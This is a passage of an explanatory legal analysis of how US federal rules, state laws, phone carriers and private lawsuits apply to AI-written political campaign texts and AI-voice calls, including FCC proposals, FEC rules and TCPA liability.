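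The association also complained that the definition would cover a volunteer who manually texts a script drafted by ChatGPT, and perhaps one who reads such a script aloud on a live call. The definition may be that broad, but the proposal would have little effect on these volunteers, because the consent notice applies only to calls and texts already subject to the TCPA's consent rules, and the notice during a call applies only to AI voices. The FCC could remove the doubt by narrowing the definition, without changing what the rule requires.

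A better objection concerns AI voices. Suppose one campaign clones its candidate's voice, with permission, to remind people to vote, and another plays an ordinary recording. Neither caller is live, yet only the first would have to mention AI. AAPC called this distinction arbitrary. A recording contains words somebody spoke, while a clone can produce words the candidate has never seen. But that difference matters less for a fixed reminder the candidate has approved than for a voice bot that makes up its answers during the call.

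The association predicted that voters would hang up before the disclosure ended, and that small campaigns would give up AI because they couldn't afford the legal advice or the risk of lawsuits. The letter gives no figures for either effect. Hang-ups are a plausible problem for phone calls, where a disclosure takes up the first few seconds, but the proposal wouldn't require a disclosure in texts. The cost argument applies to texts too, because a campaign would have to record which supporters had agreed to AI content.

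USTelecom, a trade group for phone companies, objected instead that companies would just add another line of boilerplate to their consent forms, which would tell consumers little, and that bad actors would ignore the rule, according to Communications Daily's *Industry and Consumer Groups at Odds on Need for FCCs Proposed AI* (2024). The boilerplate argument is persuasive for texts, because the line on the sign-up form is the only notice the voter would get. It is weaker for AI-voice calls, which would also open with a notice.

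### The case for the proposal

The National Consumer Law Center (2024) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center supported the broad definition but wanted the duties to depend on the risk of confusion. They divided AI calls into three kinds:

- **Simple notices in a generic voice**, such as a pharmacy's message that a prescription is ready. These would need the usual consent but no mention of AI.
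- **Simple notices in a particular person's voice.** The recipient would have to have agreed to artificial or recorded calls from that person.
- **Interactive calls**, such as surveys and debt collection. These would need specific consent to AI and a disclosure at the start.

The groups' example of the second kind was a ticket company that has a customer's consent to send recorded messages but not to call in Taylor Swift's voice. By the same logic, a voter who agreed to a party's recorded calls hasn't agreed to hear a clone of its Senate candidate's voice. A campaign voice bot that answers questions would presumably be the third kind, for which the groups thought disclosure was essential.

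The groups also suggested that the FCC could make callers comply by interpreting consent to AI calls as consent only to calls that include the disclosure. A caller who left it out would be calling without consent and would face the same liability as one who had never asked for consent.

The groups specifically supported covering texts that include AI-generated voices, but their own evidence suggests that written messages deserve attention too. They quoted a congressional working group's account of a debt collector that uses AI to draft texts, which a person reviews before they go out. The collector reported a 25% increase in payments in full with AI-written text. The figure is the company's own claim about its product, and debtors aren't voters, but campaigns use a similar method, including having a person approve each draft.

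### Still pending, with no date for a decision

The 2024 proposal was still formally pending in August 2026. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) lists it under "Long-Term Actions", with its next action "Undetermined". The last step listed is the end of the comment period in October 2024. The FCC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

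Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, voted for the proposal as a commissioner (Hill, 2024, *FCC proposes rules for AI-generated robocalls, texts*). A few weeks earlier, he had described robocalls as an area where the FCC has clear legal authority over AI (Communications Daily, 2024). But he voted only to ask for comments, not to adopt a final rule, and the agency has shown little urgency since.

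This proposal is easy to confuse with the FCC's *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements* (2024), which came out the same summer and is about political ads on radio and television. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have to ask advertisers whether an ad contains AI-generated content, air a disclosure if it does, and record this in their public political files. The proposal wouldn't cover texts, and The Desk's *FCC chair proposes AI disclosure rule for political ads on TV, radio* notes that it wouldn't cover social media or streaming video either.

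Carr voted against the broadcast proposal, which passed 3–2. In *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting* (2024), he objected to new controls on political speech "at the eleventh hour" before an election and linked the plan to the Democratic National Committee. The proposal's absence from the August 2026 agenda doesn't prove that the FCC withdrew it, because the published agenda includes only rules likely to have a significant economic effect on small businesses and other small organizations.

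A third proposal, from March 2026, would make phone, cable and satellite companies tell customers when a call is being handled outside the United States, and transfer the call to an American call center on request. The FCC asked whether to apply similar rules to texts and online chats. It said it was not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically, although it asked how AI might feature in alternatives to its plan. Under the proposal's main rules, a customer could learn which country an agent is in without being told whether the agent is a person, so the proposal doesn't replace the one from 2024.

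The FCC also asked whether callers abroad who use artificial or recorded voices should have to disclose that they are calling from another country. If it adopted such a rule for all callers, a campaign whose vendor placed AI-voice calls from overseas might have to make that disclosure. The rule wouldn't apply to a bot that only sends text messages.

### What the Federal Election Commission requires

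The FEC's disclaimer rules generally require a federal campaign to state in its public advertising that it paid for the ad. An outside group must also state whether a candidate authorized the ad. The disclaimer "Paid for by Smith for Congress" satisfies the requirement for a campaign even if AI wrote the rest of the ad.

The FEC's disclaimer rules exempt small items, such as buttons and pens, and places where a disclaimer is impracticable, such as skywriting. In a 2002 advisory opinion, the FEC applied the small-items exception to text messages, which were then limited to 160 characters. Phones now join the parts of longer messages, and a short disclaimer fits easily, so a campaign would be unwise to rely heavily on that opinion.

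In September 2024 the FEC declined a request from the advocacy group Public Citizen to write new rules on AI. It instead issued an interpretation confirming that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. Under the ban, a candidate's campaign can't damage an opponent by pretending to speak for them, and no one can raise money by falsely claiming to represent a candidate. A campaign's bot could violate the ban by posing as the opponent's staff, but probably not by posing as "Sam", a volunteer for its own candidate, because it would be speaking for that campaign.

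The FEC then lost the ability to go further when, on 1 May 2025, it fell below the four commissioners it needs for most important decisions. A year later it still couldn't write rules, issue fines or give formal legal guidance (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, 2026). In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), Broussard, one of the two remaining commissioners, urged the Senate to act on the president's two nominees. Confirming both would bring the commission to exactly four members. Major decisions require four votes (Perkins Coie, *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*, 2026), so each one would have to be unanimous.

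While the FEC lacked a quorum, House and Senate campaigns couldn't get a new opinion on whether its reasoning about New Hampshire polling calls also exempts them from state bot disclosure laws.

### Bills in Congress

The Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, a bipartisan Senate bill, would require call centers to disclose when a consumer is communicating with AI and, on request, to transfer the call to a human in the United States. The FCC describes the bill as addressing businesses' customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover a campaign asking for votes. If it did, campaigns would find it harder to provide transfers than a one-line notice, because they use bots largely to replace the staff who would otherwise answer.

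A 2024 bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski would have required disclosures in AI-produced political ads on any platform, including those beyond the FCC's reach, according to The Desk. But it might not have covered a bot's replies to individual voters, which aren't obviously ads. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The QUIET Act, a House bill, would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

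### The attempt to override state AI laws

In 2025, Congress considered a much broader measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The House passed it as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. Supporters tried again that winter to attach a ban to the annual defense bill, but failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Once Commerce had published its list, the FCC's chairman was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override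 conflicting state laws.

The FCC's August 2026 agenda doesn't list a standard of this kind, though the agenda isn't complete. No federal lawsuit against California's or New Jersey's bot law appears to have followed by early December.

The order could plausibly reach bot-disclosure laws. It singles out state laws that compel AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment, and a campaign that runs a bot is arguably a deployer. The order also calls for draft legislation to override state AI laws. The exceptions it named include child safety and data centers, but not election laws. Supporters of a single national standard can also argue that campaigns often can't tell which state a voter is in, so one state's rule may in practice govern texts sent everywhere.

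The arguments that state laws still apply are stronger, at least for the laws as they stand. An executive order directs federal agencies and doesn't cancel state laws. The Justice Department, or a campaign using the same argument as a defense, would have to persuade a court that a state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. A one-sentence notice that a bot is writing is also very different from the reports on AI models that the order seems mainly concerned with. New Jersey's law doesn't regulate how anyone builds or trains a model, and a campaign could comply using any model on the market.

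The FCC can override state law only with powers Congress has given it. Its authority over robocalls is clear, as Carr pointed out in 2024, but the TCPA doesn't mention AI models. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether the act lets the FCC set a disclosure standard for AI models.

The FCC would have a stronger legal basis if it finished its 2024 proposal, which relies on the TCPA. But that rule would hardly conflict with New Jersey's law. It would neither require nor prohibit a notice in a bot's written replies, so a campaign could easily obey both. To override the state's law, the FCC would probably have to decide that campaigns must be free to send AI-written texts without a notice. That decision would be difficult to base on the TCPA, which Congress passed to protect people from unwanted calls.

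Congress could settle by statute whether state bot disclosure rules survive. A ban on state rules for AI development would probably leave them in place, but one that covered any use of AI could override them. If Congress passed the broader ban without adding a federal disclosure rule, campaigns in every state could stop identifying their bots.

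## Who enforces the rules: phone carriers, regulators and private lawsuits

Federal law generally lets a campaign text 100,000 strangers from a voter file, but the messages still have to cross the phone carriers' networks. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon can immediately refuse even lawful texts, whereas a lawsuit may take years. *Beyond TCPA Compliance* (Ricci, 2026) describes the wireless industry's requirements as "practical gatekeepers" for business texting.

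### How a campaign registers to send texts

The major carriers created The Campaign Registry in 2020 to keep track of who sends bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The Campaign Registry's *CSP User Guide* (2026) and the texting platforms' own instructions describe a process that goes roughly like this for a candidate:

1. The campaign proves that it is a real political committee. It gives Campaign Verify, a nonpartisan service, its Federal Election Commission number or a link to its state or local filing. Campaign Verify sends a six-digit PIN, and the campaign confirms it to get a token.
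2. The campaign's texting platform registers it as a sender, giving its legal name, address and tax number. The registry checks these against outside records. The most common reason for failure is that the name and tax number don't match the federal government's files.
3. The platform describes the texting program. It must explain how people agree to receive the texts, provide at least two sample messages, and supply the automatic answers to STOP and HELP.
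4. A company that connects the platform to the carriers accepts or rejects the program. The registry itself doesn't make this decision.
5. The platform or its partner links the campaign's phone numbers to the approved program.

Campaign Verify usually decides verification requests within two business days, according to Bandwidth's *Campaign Verify tokens for political messaging*, and i360's *Steps for text registration* lists a $95 fee. Since 17 February 2026, political senders have also needed a token for toll-free numbers and for short codes, the five- or six-digit numbers that many large senders use. A campaign that skips registration risks having all its texts blocked. Talkroute's *10DLC Campaign Registration* warned customers that this blocking could start in December 2024, with no exempt uses.

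Verification also determines how fast a campaign can send texts. A committee with a token can send 4,500 texts a minute on AT&T's network and has no daily limit at T-Mobile. A tax-exempt issue group can register for political texting without a token, but it normally starts with a limit of 2,000 T-Mobile texts a day and needs further vetting to raise it. If 30,000 of the 100,000 voters in the earlier example used T-Mobile, a group at that starting limit would need 15 days to text each of them once.

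### Consent rules that go beyond the law

The standards behind these checks come from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association. CTIA's *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2023) is nominally voluntary, but Ricci writes that carriers have made compliance mandatory for bulk senders. The code says political campaigns, like other organizations, should get people's consent before texting them, whether or not the TCPA requires it. Read literally, this rules out texting people from a voter file who haven't consented. The code also tells senders not to use rented, bought or shared opt-in lists.

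The code is less clear about what kind of consent a request for a vote needs. It calls for written consent to promotional messages, which it describes as containing a sales or marketing promotion. But it also lists prompting someone to "go somewhere, or otherwise take action" as a feature of such messages, as a text urging people to go and vote does. The FCC, by contrast, classifies a request for a vote as informational.

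Campaigns still text people who never opted in, and the registration process probably helps explain how. Campaigns must describe how people opt in, but the registry's guide doesn't mention checking consent for each phone number. A reviewer who sees a sign-up form on a campaign's website can't easily tell that most of the numbers came from elsewhere.

Carriers treat campaign texts the same whether or not a person presses "send" on each one. P2P vendors relied on that manual step to stay outside the TCPA's consent rule. Under CTIA's code, a text from a campaign or its volunteers counts as organizational traffic even if it is conversational and low in volume. The texting company Twilio likewise treats every message on its service as sent by an application, regardless of content.

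A texting bot fits CTIA's code best when the voter texts first. If a yard sign gives a number to text with questions, and the bot only answers what people ask, CTIA expects no further permission. A bot that answers replies to an unrequested text doesn't qualify, because the campaign started the exchange.

The carriers' opt-out rules are also broader than the FCC's. CTIA expects senders to honor opt-outs even from people who never consented, and to act on ordinary phrases such as "please opt me out" as well as STOP. T-Mobile's *Code of Conduct* (2020) lets people withdraw consent "at any time and in any way" and specifically requires political campaigns to honor STOP. A campaign that relied on the FCC's new rule to ignore a reply such as "leave me alone" could therefore still break its carrier's rules.

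### Few rules for AI-written replies

CTIA's code doesn't mention AI, and T-Mobile's code, which predates ChatGPT by two years, has no section on it. Both may still be in use, since the campaign texting platform Scale to Win lists them among its *Industry Standards*. The registry's July 2026 guide lists yes-or-no questions about a texting program, on topics such as loans, web links and age-restricted content, but none about whether software writes the messages.

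CTIA tells senders to prevent content that is misleading or intended to deceive, and this general rule might still cover a bot that poses as "Sam from the local office". It is less clear whether the rule covers a bot that just doesn't mention it is software, because CTIA's code has no bot disclosure rule.

Sample messages are also a poor way to review a bot. A platform can submit at most five, which is enough for a program that sends everyone the same text. But the bot in the earlier example writes about 11,000 replies that nobody has seen in advance. Reviewers can approve the opening text and a few typical answers, but they can't know what the bot will write to a voter who tries to provoke it.

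Carriers also filter texts after approving a program. Alex Bobotek, an AT&T engineer who chaired an industry committee on mobile abuse, discussed the problem of political texts in AdExchanger's *Text messaging captures the spotlight this year*. Filters treat one-way traffic, large batches and stilted phrases like "reply HERE" as signs of spam, and political texts often have all of these. A bot that opens with a natural question and gets answers may look less like spam, but probably only modestly so. In the example, the campaign sends about 111,000 texts and receives roughly 11,000, or one for every ten sent.

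If T-Mobile finds a very serious violation, its code provides for immediate suspension and gives the messaging provider 24 to 48 hours to fix the problem and report back. A suspension could keep a campaign from texting during the last weekend before an election. T-Mobile also began imposing new fines on messaging vendors, not ordinary phone users, in January 2024, according to PolitiFact's *T-Mobile isn’t fining its customers*.

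### The complaint that carriers control political speech

Responsible Enterprises Against Consumer Harassment (R.E.A.C.H.), which represents companies that call and text consumers, argues that carriers have become censors. In January 2025 it petitioned the FCC to stop them from blocking texts because of their content, or blocking any text that complies with the TCPA. TCPAWorld's *Make Our Phones Great Again* (2025), written by a supporter of the petition, claims that carriers have blocked billions of lawful calls and texts, some for using words like "free" or "debt". The group also wants the FCC to consider closing The Campaign Registry or forcing its sale to an American owner, because campaigns must disclose their texting plans to the registry and its parent company is foreign.

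The figure of billions comes from the group itself, but carriers do judge texts by content. T-Mobile's code, for example, bans texts about debt consolidation and gambling, even where those businesses are legal. The group also has a point about transparency, because under CTIA's code providers "may" notify a sender when they block its messages. A campaign might therefore not learn before election day that its texts never arrived.

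The petition has a serious legal weakness, though. A common carrier, such as a traditional telephone company, generally has to serve everyone on reasonable terms. The FCC decided in 2018 that texting is not a common-carrier service, and the FCC (2023) repeated this in an order on blocking illegal texts. The First Amendment doesn't help much either, because it restricts the government, not private companies. In 2023 the FCC took a more limited step, requiring carriers to keep a point of contact for senders whose texts they had blocked by mistake.

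NCLC (2024) and other consumer groups urged the FCC not to interfere with the carriers' rules, particularly the requirement that businesses get consent before texting. CTIA says its research found that 90% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans think campaigns should have to get consent. CTIA isn't a neutral pollster, but the similar figures make it harder to portray the consent rule as partisan. The petition was still pending in May 2026, when TCPAWorld hoped the FCC would soon seek comment on it.

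In *FCC’s Robotext Rule Could Result in Voter Suppression*, Erwin objected to a 2024 proposal that carriers block texts after the FCC notifies them of suspected illegal messages. Erwin feared that officials could shut down an opponent's get-out-the-vote program on suspicion alone, too close to the election for the campaign to respond. Erwin concedes that the proposal doesn't explicitly give the FCC that power. Still, this is a stronger free-speech argument than the one against carriers, because the government would be choosing which texts to stop.

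Apple added another filter in 2025 with iOS 26, which lets iPhone users send texts from unknown numbers to a separate list. The National Republican Senatorial Committee warned before the release that this could cost it $25 million in fundraising, according to Daring Fireball's *Republican Election Group Is Attempting to Organize Against Text Message Filtering* (2025). The committee put the wider losses at more than half a billion dollars. KSL's *This new Apple iOS feature could threaten Republican fundraising* reported that the committee complained it had already met the standards of Campaign Verify and the registry, including proof of opt-in.

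The half-billion figure looks exaggerated. Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* says the unknown-senders setting is off by default, although it stays on for people who had already turned on an older version. Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here’s What Campaigners Should Know* noted that a separate spam filter is on by default, which may matter more. The unknown-senders setting is also hard to call censorship, since the recipient chooses it. But it could hurt texting bots more than ordinary campaign texts, because a bot can't hold a conversation until a voter notices the opening text and replies.

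### What voters can win in court

Under the TCPA, the recipient of a text sent without the required consent can sue for $500, and the court can raise this to $1,500 if the violation was willful or knowing. The money goes to the person who sues, though Tatango's *Political SMS Marketing* calls it a fine, and no regulator has to act first.

One voter's $500 would hardly pay for a lawyer. The risk for campaigns comes from class actions, which combine the claims of everyone who got the same text. This table shows the most a campaign could owe in the earlier example if every text in a row needed consent and none had it:

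| Texts | Number | At $500 each | At $1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening texts | 100,000 | $50 million | $150 million |
| The bot's replies | 11,000 | $5.5 million | $16.5 million |
| A follow-up three days later | 6,000 | $3 million | $9 million |

The campaign owes nothing under this rule if the texts didn't need consent. That is more likely in all three rows, because the numbers came from a voter file and the software isn't an autodialer under *Duguid*. Even if the bot's replies did need consent, many of the voters who asked the bot questions had probably consented.

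The size of the possible award still affects campaigns that expect to win in court. A 2% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $1 million, before legal fees, so a campaign might reasonably pay to settle a weak claim.

A private lawsuit can take years. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the committee in January 2026, more than five years after the committee sent its text in October 2020. Howard could point to a recorded voice, but a voter who sued over a purely written conversation with a bot would have to show that the campaign had used an autodialer or broken some other law.

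AI could matter more to the amount of damages. Suppose the bot's texts needed consent and a voter replied "leave me alone". If the vendor's records showed that the software labeled this a refusal and then texted the voter again, the voter would have strong evidence that the violation was knowing. The campaign's best defense would be that it had properly designated another way to opt out under the FCC's new rule. A volunteer who overlooked the same message and texted again could more plausibly claim to have made a mistake.

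### The FCC's fines for election calls

The FCC can seek penalties without waiting for a voter to sue. Its two best-known fines for deceptive election calls are $5.1 million against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman for calls in 2020 and $6 million against Steve Kramer for the fake Biden call in 2024. Swenson reported that Wohl and Burkman also faced criminal charges over their calls.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the FCC's penalty orders don't violate the right to a jury trial, because nobody has to obey them until a court has ruled. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that someone who refuses to pay owes nothing unless the Justice Department sues and wins. The jury would decide the case anew, without deferring to the FCC's view of the facts or the law. In the meantime, the unpaid penalty accrues no interest, and the FCC can't hold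 it against the person in its other proceedings.

Unless the three men have paid voluntarily, the government would therefore have to win in court to collect. It has five years from each final order to sue. Kramer's penalty was still only a proposal in May 2024, according to FCC's *Commissioner Gomez Approves Enforcement and National Security Proposals* (2024), so the deadline to sue him can't arrive before May 2029.

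Neither fine is a precedent for penalizing a campaign over a bot's texts. Both cases involved voice calls, and under *Trim* a written text does not contain a voice. The New Hampshire calls also displayed false caller information. The TCPA's caller ID rules also cover texts, but a campaign that texts from its own registered number isn't hiding its identity.

The Supreme Court's decision may also make campaigns less afraid of the FCC. The Congressional Research Service says more companies could now refuse to pay and wait for a trial, and that the Justice Department may decline to sue because of limited resources or other priorities. The decision to enforce an FCC penalty against a campaign would therefore rest with a department whose leaders the president appoints. Private lawsuits don't depend on the government deciding to sue, so they are the more credible threat when a text needs consent.

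### Who is liable for a vendor's bot

A bot's text may involve three organizations: the campaign that ordered it, the vendor that runs the bot and sends the text, and the company that supplies the language model. The TCPA makes it unlawful to "make" a call without the required consent, so liability depends mainly on who made the call.

Under its 2015 order, the FCC determines who made a call by looking at who took the steps needed to physically place it, and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as having placed it too. The FCC applied this test to YouMail, an app that automatically texts people who call its users, and decided that YouMail didn't make those texts, because it had no real involvement in whether, when or to whom they were sent, or in their content.

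A vendor that only provides a P2P platform could compare itself to YouMail, since the campaign supplies the list and the script and its volunteers press "send". The comparison is weaker for a company like Convos, which advises clients on opening texts and runs the software that writes the replies. If a text needed consent, such a vendor would have trouble arguing that it was a mere conduit. Trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's test after *McLaughlin*, but they would face much the same questions in interpreting the word "make".

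Hiring a vendor doesn't necessarily protect a campaign from liability. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez*, the Navy hired an advertising agency to recruit by text, and the agency hired another company, which texted more than 100,000 people. The Navy had approved texts only to people who had opted in, but Jose Gomez said he never had. The Ninth Circuit held that the agency could be liable for texts its subcontractor sent, and the Supreme Court refused to let the agency share the government's immunity. A campaign has no such immunity. It could argue that its vendor ignored instructions, but that defense would be weak if the campaign supplied the phone numbers or approved the program.

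The model provider is the least exposed under the consent rule because it generates the words but normally doesn't choose the phone numbers or send the texts. That could change if it also supplied an AI agent that controlled the texting account and decided whom to contact. A false statement about an opponent would raise different questions, such as defamation, where the author of the words matters more than the sender.

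Carriers assign responsibility more simply. T-Mobile's code makes the companies that connect directly to its network "solely responsible" for the senders they bring. If contracts allow, those companies can pass the cost to the texting platform, and the platform can pass it to the campaign. Contracts can also settle who pays for a TCPA lawsuit, but they don't stop a voter from suing everyone involved. A losing candidate's committee may have little money left by the time a court rules, so a voter's lawyer has reason to sue the vendor as well.
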